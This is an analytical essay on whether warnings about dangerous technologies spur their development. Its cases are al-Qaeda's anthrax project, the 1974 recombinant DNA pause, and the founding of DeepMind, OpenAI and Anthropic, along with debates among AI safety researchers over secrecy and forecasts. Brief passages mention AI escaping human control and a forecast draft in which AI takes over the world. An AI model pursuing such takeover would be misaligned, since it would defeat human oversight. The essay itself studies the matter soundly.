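In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, about a book on biological and chemical weapons. The message was on a computer that a journalist later bought in Kabul. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes Zawahiri as writing that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he explained, by worrying aloud again and again about how simple they were to make from ordinary materials.

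He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Investigators in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of the scene.

There are other explanations for al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests frustration with a stalled nuclear programme as one possible motive. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, describes a much older ambition, which led al-Qaeda to pay $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. These accounts are compatible with the memo if al-Qaeda already wanted a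 weapon of mass destruction and the public alarm helped it to choose which one. Zawahiri was also arguing for a project, so he had a reason to emphasise his enemy's fear. Still, people rarely write down that a warning attracted them, as Zawahiri did in the memo.

The project began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, the Pakistani microbiologist Rauf Ahmed, wrote from Europe that he could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

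Harmouch says that the two men did obtain anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. Rauf's own letters contradict this for the first phase. Whether they had a strain in the second phase is less certain, since anthrax is common in Afghan cattle and a competent microbiologist could have isolated one from them. But they would still have had to produce, refine and spread the spores, and even state programmes had trouble with this. Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money, sprayed a harmless vaccine strain over part of Tokyo. The public alarm had made the weapon sound much easier to produce than it was, which may have both attracted al-Qaeda and wasted its time.

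### The pause on recombinant DNA

The best-known warning that led to restraint came from the scientists doing the work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying tumour virus genes or new antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal Science asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the key method, were among the signatories.

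The letter named the experiments to postpone, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or join their DNA to that of animal viruses. It also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them, while the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The NIH issued guidelines on this basis in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

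This warning led to a pause even though it publicised a powerful technique along with its dangers. But its effect was limited. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while its government was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons. Open laboratories had strong reasons to follow the rules because they depended on grants and reputation, but a secret weapons programme didn't depend on either.

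### Comparing the cases with AI

| Warning | Was the idea already known? | Who could use it? | Did the builder share the danger? | Did it come with a workable rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein–Szilard letter, 1939 | Yes, even in newspapers | A few major powers | Little, since the target was an enemy | No, it encouraged research |
| Flyorov's letter, 1942 | Yes, but not that others were building | A few major powers | Little, for the same reason | No, it urged research |
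| Alarm about anthrax, late 1990s | Yes, in books and journals | States, and perhaps a skilled group | Little, apart from accidents | None that would bind al-Qaeda |
| Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | Yes, among biologists | Specialist laboratories | Yes, beginning with its own staff | Yes, a pause on named experiments |
| Warnings that AI could speed up its own development | Yes, since 1965 | A few developers with enough chips | Yes, if people lose control | None that developers have agreed |

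Biologists paused while governments built bombs, and novelty cannot explain the difference because the idea was already known in every case. The number of actors does not explain it either, since there were fewer wartime powers than biology laboratories, yet the powers were much less able to cooperate. The last two columns fit the outcomes better, although four cases are far too few to establish a rule.

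AI looks closer to recombinant DNA than to the atomic bomb in that its danger is shared. But a biologist who postponed a risky experiment removed the danger of an accident in that laboratory, while an AI developer who stops is still exposed to whatever a rival builds. In Tan's model of preemption, greater danger is not a deterrent in this situation. The biologists also gave up little, since their rule delayed a few kinds of experiment by some months and included a way to resume them. A limit on automated AI research would affect work central to each developer's business, and developers would have trouble checking the software running in a rival's data centre.

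All these comparisons with AI are weaker because AI developers can profit from partial success. An unfinished atomic bomb was worth nothing to the government paying for it, so somebody had to persuade Roosevelt and Stalin to take the risk. Al-Qaeda likewise gained nothing from its failed anthrax project. An AI system that can do only a fifth of a researcher's work can still be sold, and the income helps to pay for the next one. AI developers therefore need less persuading than wartime governments did, which makes it less likely that a warning prompted them to start. Someone who enters the field because of an exaggerated warning can also make money without achieving an intelligence explosion, so they are less likely to leave in disappointment.

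The same returns make restraint more expensive. When Berg and his colleagues asked for their pause, no company was selling medicines made with recombinant DNA. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major company to sell them, in 1976, the year after Asilomar. The NIH guidelines were binding for laboratories that took NIH grants but voluntary for private companies. AI developers already sell products and have investors who expect returns, and no single public funder has as much power over them as the NIH had over those laboratories.

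## Did fear of dangerous AI help to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic?

People who said they feared advanced AI founded or financed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now leading its development. These companies' histories are a closer test of attention hazards than wartime physics is, because the founders were choosing whether to enter a field with few competitors, and some of the founders' private emails have become public.

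Warnings could have helped to create these companies by giving the founders the idea of building AGI, by bringing them money and staff, or by giving them a reason to compete with someone already building it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A founder who wanted to build AGI before hearing any warning may still have met an investor at a conference about the danger.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, took the idea from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a hopeful 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told TIME that he read it while working as a software engineer, and put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. In 2003 he started a doctorate, and his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a prize. He met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers in London, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman,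 a childhood friend of Hassabis.

Legg knew the warnings too. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres notes that Legg contributed to a mailing list that Yudkowsky created in 2001. In 2011 Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's forum. But the mailing list's advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the mission of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In those years some of the people who worried about such a machine also hoped to build it, so anything Legg learned from them encouraged building it as much as it warned of the danger.

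Hassabis also seems to have had the ambition already. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Mallaby (2026) describes him as a chess prodigy and gifted teenage programmer who turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18. According to a passage quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the book, Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists working on it in seclusion.

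There is much better evidence that people who gave warnings helped DeepMind find its first major investor, Peter Thiel. In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and danger of AGI. Millicosm's *Book Review*, another review of Mallaby's history, recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that drew on interviews with more than 80 people, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. It puts the investment by Thiel and his firm at £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million, while Torres gives $1.85 million.

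It is less clear how much DeepMind needed the introduction. Hassabis told the Times that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to talk about chess because he knew Thiel loved it. Someone that determined might have found another way to meet Thiel, or another investor. But few people took AGI seriously in 2010. If DeepMind's funding had come two years later, it would have been hiring just as much larger companies began to bid for the same researchers.

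Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. According to *Book review*, DeepMind appealed to him partly as a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he had decided against investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who invested in 2011, fits the critics' account better. Torres writes that Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced Tallinn that AGI might threaten human survival.

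Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is the best example of a warning about AI helping to fund its development. Metz and colleagues describe a lunch in about 2012 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where he told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars as an escape from dangers on Earth. Hassabis, who was himself trying to build superintelligent machines at DeepMind, replied that the plan would work as long as such machines did not follow people there. Musk was speechless, because he had not thought of that danger, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

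### OpenAI

Musk's investment did not give him control of DeepMind, and in early 2014 he tried to buy the company. Hassabis sold it to Google instead, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and in August Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book cannot have been the source of his alarm, since he had already invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it, but it may have strengthened the alarm and helped him explain it.

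Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, shared the worry. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. On 25 May that year he sent Musk an email that is the best single piece of evidence about OpenAI's origins. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through a lawsuit and by OpenAI, reproduces the email in full.

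Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He argued that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like pay if it worked. Two hours later Musk answered that it was "probably worth a conversation".

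Altman never explains in the email why anyone would want to stop AI, presumably because both men took the danger for granted. The decision to build depends on his next claim, that AI is coming whatever they do, for which he gives no argument. As in Tan's model of preemption, someone who accepts that claim has little reason to hold back, however great the danger.

A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The project would aim to build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". A board of five, including Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. They had also been discussing a public letter on regulation. Altman advised releasing it only after the new laboratory had got going, because he suspected that more people would support it then. Musk replied "Agree on all". The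 appeal for restraint came second because it needed other people's support, whereas they could start building without it.

Musk later gave a more dramatic explanation in court. He sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit. At the trial in April 2026, he testified that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk then wanted an open-source nonprofit, which he saw as the opposite of Google.

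The dates do not fit this story well. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Altman had sent his first email more than a month earlier, and Musk had already agreed to the plan. Unless Page had used the insult before the party, it may have made Musk more determined but cannot have given him the idea.

Google's power mattered to both men. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Altman told the court that OpenAI's founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk nobody has more to* (2026). Both had an interest in giving these accounts, since Musk was trying to show that OpenAI had abandoned a charitable mission and Altman was trying to show that Musk had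 wanted control for himself. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits because it found that Musk had sued too late. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers were not yet opponents, although lawyers and OpenAI chose many of the ones the public has seen.

In the later emails, worry about AI quickly became worry about a competitor. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation to humanity winning rather than any one company. Three months later Musk told him they would get "whipped by Deepmind" unless they hired the best people in the world. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".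 Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes another message, in which Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever described Musk as concerned that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". In the excerpt in Tech Emails, an archive of the trial exhibits, they added that they were concerned about this too.

Musk and his co-founders were therefore afraid of who would control AI as well as of AI escaping control. The idea of an intelligence explosion connects the two fears. If AI improves slowly, others can catch up with the first company to reach AGI, but if AI rapidly improves itself, that company might gain power over everyone else. OpenAI's founders knew this argument. In January 2016 Musk forwarded them a warning from a correspondent that publishing all their research might make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that in a "hard takeoff", a sudden intelligence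 explosion, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware might use OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. The warning influenced his view of what to publish, but he did not suggest that they stop building AI.

Fear of dangerous AI brought OpenAI money from Musk, who gave at least $38 million. The evidence that it also attracted staff is weaker. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI laboratory. When Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, he told Musk that the staff were all motivated by the mission, but he still wanted to raise their pay, and OpenAI gave each of them another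 $100,000. He and Musk drafted opening paragraphs for the launch, which Musk said was meant to attract top talent. Those paragraphs are about benefiting humanity and spreading power widely, and do not mention catastrophe. The researchers evidently accepted less money for a cause, but they were not necessarily motivated by fear of AI.

### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer [Yudkowsky] has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", as quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind to find funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", as the Indian newspaper DT Next reports, and suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

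Altman had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky was one of OpenAI's harshest critics, and the compliment made the company look like a product of his own work. Torres thinks Altman was partly trolling him but was not wrong. The reporting on Thiel independently supports the claim about DeepMind, but the claim about OpenAI depends much more on Altman's word, since neither his first email to Musk nor the fuller plan of June 2015 mentions Yudkowsky. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote to Altman that, as far as he could remember, they had never met, so any influence probably came through Yudkowsky's writings and their readers.

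Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's creation as a disaster. An article reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) recounts a podcast on which he said that he had cried by himself late at night after OpenAI appeared, thinking "We will not rise above." In a 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which Eric Markowitz discusses in an investment newsletter, he said that on the day of the launch he realised humanity probably would not survive. These remarks are compatible with Altman's claim that Yudkowsky helped to bring OpenAI about. His warnings could have led others to act against his wishes, and we would expect him to be dismayed if they had.

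### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders did not need to learn about AGI from warnings, because they were already working towards it at OpenAI. Dario Amodei had led the development of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He also took the danger seriously. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that Torres quotes, he said he could see no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, and that people should treat this as at least a tail risk (an unlikely but extreme outcome).

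According to Metz and colleagues, Amodei was unhappy about OpenAI's $1 billion deal with Microsoft in 2019 because he thought it was making the company too commercial. Five people familiar with the matter told them that he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman. The attempt failed, and the researchers left. In 2021 a group of about 15 engineers and scientists set up Anthropic, planning to build AI under very tight controls. The dispute was clearly about both safety and who should run OpenAI, but this account does not show which mattered more.

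Anthropic's founders could have left OpenAI without building frontier models. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that researchers need such models to study their dangers, and that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. The second argument repeats the reasoning of Altman's email, except that OpenAI is now one of the companies to worry about. It also overlooks that a careful newcomer can make the others hurry. The argument succeeds only if the good that Anthropic does through its research and example outweighs the harm of that added haste.

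People who feared AI also helped fund and staff Anthropic at the start. Tallinn put in $25 million and led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Many of the early employees were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can and considers AI one of the gravest dangers. Amazon and Google invested far more in 2023, but by then Anthropic had staff and models to show them.

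The table grades how well the evidence supports each kind of influence.

| Company | Warnings gave the founders the idea | Warnings brought money or staff | Warnings gave a reason to compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Weak: Legg began with an optimist's book | Strong for money, through Yudkowsky, Tallinn and Musk | Weak: it had few rivals in 2010 |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Moderate: Altman credits Yudkowsky, and Musk recalls learning of the danger from Hassabis | Strong for Musk's money, weak for staff | Strong: the founders wrote it down at the time |
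| Anthropic, 2021 | Weak: its founders were already building large models | Strong for both | Moderate: fear was mixed with disputes about business and leadership |

### What would have happened without the warnings?

None of these grades measures the counterfactual effect, since the field might have moved just as fast without these founders.

The technical advance behind the race came from people who did not share the fear at the time. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Hinton did not then believe that human-level AI was near. Legg told TIME that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, had thought his forecast for 2028 pretty crazy until 2023.

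Companies reacted to the result at once. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three researchers $12 million, and Hinton responded by organising an auction for their services between Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million, although the bids were still rising. The auction also helped to persuade Hassabis that DeepMind could not stay independent. Large companies were evidently ready to spend heavily on AI for ordinary commercial reasons two years before *Superintelligence* and three years before OpenAI.

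Google continued to build up its own research. In a 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, compared with OpenAI's 600. According to CNN's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Altman testified that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google had seemed so far ahead. Google would therefore very probably have developed advanced AI even without the warnings, though perhaps with fewer strong competitors.

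Fear of AI had helped to create both OpenAI and Anthropic, and their rivalry led companies to release chatbots sooner. According to *Book review*, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until late 2022, when OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Google then rushed out its own chatbot, Bard. Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". If neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had existed, Google might have kept its chatbots in the laboratory for longer, although another startup or Microsoft could have forced it to release them later. The warnings probably affected the speed and number of competitors more than whether anyone built advanced AI at all.

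Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer disagrees, pointing out that much of the book's own analysis shows Altman and Musk starting a race for reasons unrelated to China, and that hostile countries have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons. The auction suggests that some commercial contest was coming, but it does not show that the contest had to be for AGI or move so fast.

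### Did the founders make AI development more careful?

Torres blames the people who warned of doom, arguing that they funded the companies, popularised the idea of AGI, organised conferences about it and supplied many of the staff. Torres thinks they did so because they expected somebody to build AGI eventually and thought that it had better be them. Altman made almost exactly this argument in his 2015 email, which is strong evidence for Torres's explanation. But Torres also finds it plausible that there would be no AGI race at all without the doomers, which gives too little weight to Google. Google had money, chips and some of the best researchers, and its co-founder Page wanted to pursue his vision of a digital utopia.

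A common reply is that these founders might have built AI anyway, with less care. This is most plausible for DeepMind, since Legg and Hassabis both wanted to build AGI before Yudkowsky helped them find an investor. They also acted on their awareness of the danger. When they and Suleyman sold the company to Google for $650 million, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee its AGI work. They turned down Facebook, which offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions. Legg went on to lead a team working on AGI safety.

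The reply is less convincing for OpenAI. Altman said he started it because somebody other than Google should build AI first, and he nearly gave up because Google was so far ahead. If neither he nor Musk had feared a future controlled by Google, they might not have started a laboratory at all. If Anthropic had not been founded, its founders would probably have kept building large models at OpenAI. The industry would then have had one fewer competitor, but also one fewer company whose founders wanted tighter controls.

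The founders' precautions did not always work as intended. DeepMind's ethics board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, with Musk present. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there, then used the information to "double-cross" Hassabis by helping to found OpenAI. The emails show that Musk and Altman had agreed on their own plan weeks earlier, so the meeting did not give them the idea, but a board set up for safety may have helped a competitor. At OpenAI, Altman proposed in November 2015 that the board must approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Within two years the founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and that a nonprofit could not raise it.

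Some people who worry about AI still think this outcome is better than the likely alternative, AGI built by a financial firm or a large technology company whose leaders had never thought about the risks. They may be right, since Google might have taken fewer precautions if it had never bought DeepMind. But Hassabis had hoped to unite the best researchers in a single careful project, and Musk feared that project because Hassabis and Google would control it. Both men thought AI was dangerous, but neither trusted the other to build it, so their shared fear helped to produce rival companies.

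## Why did AI safety researchers hold back forecasts, and why did they begin to publish them?

While OpenAI and DeepMind competed, some of the researchers who shared the founders' fears decided to say less in public. Some kept technical results private in case they helped others build AI faster. Some would not say when they expected powerful AI to arrive, or why. Some stayed away from governments and the public because they thought others were better placed to do that work, or because they feared doing it badly, which was the worry behind Karnofsky's advice to choose messages carefully. Only some of these reasons for silence had to do with attention hazards.

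### Keeping research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, had the clearest policy. In November 2018, its *2018 Update* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

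MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Its researchers thought that everyone, themselves included, was still too confused to state the problem precisely, and they could not predict whether reducing that confusion would also help people build AI. They illustrated the difficulty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks an upper and a lower bound for each number, which shows how large the rounding errors could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so ideas like it would be safe to spread widely. Probability theory was central to discovering the methods that recognise cats in photographs, although it cannot do this by itself. If ideas about alignment turned out to be like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AI years later in ways nobody had foreseen.

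MIRI reported that this worry also made many of its researchers shy away from ideas whose dangerous uses they had not yet thought through, and that they brainstormed more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them have an idea first and judge its risks later. Some of MIRI's other reasons were unrelated to danger. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and few AI researchers had any use for them. MIRI admitted that the policy had a real drawback, since it would make it harder to collaborate with outsiders working on the same problems.

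None of these reasons concerns warnings. MIRI did say that it was not doing outreach, though it thought well-aimed outreach could be highly valuable. It explained that most of the research inspired by worries about AGI already served that purpose, and that MIRI was better at working on the technical problem directly. The 2018 policy is therefore poor evidence that MIRI feared its warnings would start a race.

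### Openness about code and openness about expectations

The year before, Bostrom had argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness involves several separate choices. He thought sharing safety techniques was unambiguously good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He worried more about sharing algorithms and source code, mainly because it would narrow the gap between rivals. He expected such sharing to have a modest effect on the overall speed of AI development.

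He imagined a leading developer that needs six more months to design and test its controls after the rest of its AI is working. The developer can take that time if it has a year's lead, but if its rivals have the same code, a less careful one may overtake it. The more rivals are close behind, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities and expected progress could worsen the race, but that it would also help societies to plan and could direct more money to safety if the risks turned out to be high. A government that wanted control of a project could also see more easily when and where to step in. He expected people to disagree about whom to tell. Technocrats might fear that a wide public debate would produce more anger than understanding, while believers in direct democracy might say that the subject was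 too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and officials. He did not settle that disagreement, but he pointed out that society can get the benefits of foresight without seeing any code. His paper therefore offers little support for keeping forecasts secret just because algorithms should be.

### Forecasts and recipes

On the forums where AI safety researchers write, people argued about forecasts of when AI would arrive, which they call timelines. One contributor recalled being discouraged from writing a blog post about timelines, on the grounds that a real conversation about them in those circles would make AI arrive sooner. Another participant quoted this, found the reasoning hard to believe and asked whether anybody would defend it.

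A few people thought that public discussion of AI timelines had sped up AI development somewhat. Their main example was the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing kinds of AI models will keep improving as developers make them larger and train them on more data. One participant thought that talk of short timelines had encouraged research on scaling, which in turn made OpenAI keener to build very large models. If so, the talk was an attention hazard, as critics had feared. But this was one person's impression, and they still guessed that public discussion had done more good than harm.

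By 2021 others thought it was too late to worry about drawing attention to scaling. OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before, and a company head who had not been persuaded by that was unlikely to change course because of another forum post. The counterargument was that most AI companies still did not take scaling seriously, so published forecasts could persuade many of them to do so.

Participants distinguished a forecast from the technical reasoning behind it. "AGI may come within ten years" gives a developer nothing to build with, but adding "because these two methods will fit together" suggests an experiment. One proposal was that forecasters publish their probabilities, say roughly how much of their reasoning they were withholding, and explain the rest. Szilard's experience fits this advice, since he failed to suppress the idea of a chain reaction but helped keep the finding about graphite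 secret.

The distinction is less helpful with attention hazards, because the claim alone does the damage. A minister can fund a national project without knowing which two methods will fit together. One of the people who considered forum posts harmless accepted this, and said it would be different if a famous AI researcher or a politician announced that a focused project could build AGI now.

Researchers also had reputational reasons to keep forecasts to themselves. Short timelines sounded eccentric, and a forecaster whose predicted date passes without incident may be ignored the next time they give a warning. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone withheld a forecast to keep a dangerous idea from spreading or to protect their own reputation.

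### The missing chapter of "What 2026 Looks Like"

The best-known forecast of those years was published without its ending, apparently on purpose. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year story about AI that begins in 2022. He wrote the most realistic account of 2022 he could, then wrote 2023 as if that account had come true, and so on. He intended to continue until the story reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, but it stops in 2026, with AI assistants doing serious work and chatbots talking about their feelings.

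Much of Kokotajlo's story came true. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to cover the cost of training their models, and that by 2025 developers would be less excited about making models bigger than about letting them run for longer before answering. He was wrong to expect the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and he told Collier that he had probably been wrong about propaganda, which in the story divides the internet into separate political territories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" before listing the exceptions. Its author, Scott Alexander, helped write "AI 2027" and so had a stake in Kokotajlo's reputation, but the record is impressive even when judged more strictly.

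In the original post and at least twice afterward, Kokotajlo explained why he had stopped. He doesn't mention a fear of speeding AI up in any of these accounts. In 2021 he wrote that he was posting the first five years to get feedback that would help him with the rest. In a review of his own post, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, he revealed that AI took over the world in his unfinished draft of 2027. He had found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about and wanted to get the earlier years online first. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he "basically chickened out" and deleted the last chapter because the loop of automated research was starting to take off in the story and there was too much uncertainty. "Chickened out" may hint at some fear of how people would react, but the reason he gives each time is that he did not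 know what to write.

The omission still misled people. Kokotajlo thought many readers who expected AGI to be more than 20 years away had found the story roughly right, without noticing how close its AI systems were to automating AI research. His own median estimate for AGI at the time was around 2029. An official who read the post in 2021 would have learned about chatbots and propaganda, but would have had to work out the intelligence explosion on their own.

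By the forum's standard, the half he left out was also less useful to developers than the half he published. The published half describes models that write notes to themselves as they work, and groups of models that divide up a task, which are at least hints about what to build. The draft ending was about takeover, and he had written little about how AI development would accelerate. There is also no sign that the hints mattered. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was, and developers could ask the same question.

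### What changed after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon every government and large investor had heard of it. Keeping quiet about AI in general could no longer prevent much harm, since a warning can draw attention only to something people are overlooking. The narrower idea that AI might automate its own development was much less familiar, so officials could still learn something new from a forecast about it.

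Two open letters then made it easier for researchers to voice alarm. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio and Musk signed it. In May a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so a researcher who talked about extinction was now repeating a concern that leaders of the field had publicly endorsed.

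Kokotajlo later made this argument himself, replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog. He wrote that critics had dismissed such fears as science fiction for decades, but that this was becoming hard to do credibly when the biggest technology companies said they would soon build superintelligence and the most-cited AI scientists said it could kill everyone.

Meanwhile Kokotajlo was losing confidence in the developers. He worked at OpenAI for two years and resigned in 2024. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret, or lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the demand after a public outcry in which many employees took his side. The secrecy in this dispute served only the company, but when Kokotajlo explained his loss of faith to Patel,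 he talked mostly about what people in AI companies planned to do with a lead.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind on secrecy

He described the traditional view in AI safety, which he had once held, that anyone trying to build AGI should guard its secrets and publish little, because publication helps less responsible developers catch up. Under this plan, which applies Bostrom's point about the six months, a responsible developer would get to AGI first, stop, and use up its lead making the system safe.

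By April 2025 Kokotajlo no longer expected anyone to carry out the last step. He thought a company with a lead of three or six months would most likely keep going, because many people in the companies seemed to intend to. Some of them believed their models were already well behaved, apart from a few faults they were fixing. Others were more worried but expected to solve the problems along the way, without slowing down much.

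An example with invented numbers shows why this matters so much. Suppose secrecy adds 40 percentage points to the chance that the leading developer has a long enough lead to make its system safe. The lead is useful only if the developer spends it on safety, which happens with probability q, so secrecy adds 40q points to the chance of a safe system. Suppose openness would add 10 points, because more outside researchers could help. Secrecy is then much better than openness if q is 80%, because it adds 32 points, but worse if q is 10%, when it adds only 4. The two policies are equally good at 25%. Someone who comes to trust the leader less can therefore switch from favoring secrecy to favoring openness without changing their mind about rivals or leaks.

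Kokotajlo also came to give more weight to outside help. He said that on current trends, the safety of the most advanced AI would depend on roughly ten alignment experts isolated inside the leading company. He wanted 100 or even 500, spread across companies and nonprofits and talking to one another, with academics testing the developers' assumptions in small experiments of their own. Bostrom's 2017 paper suggests why outsiders might be especially good at this. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety.

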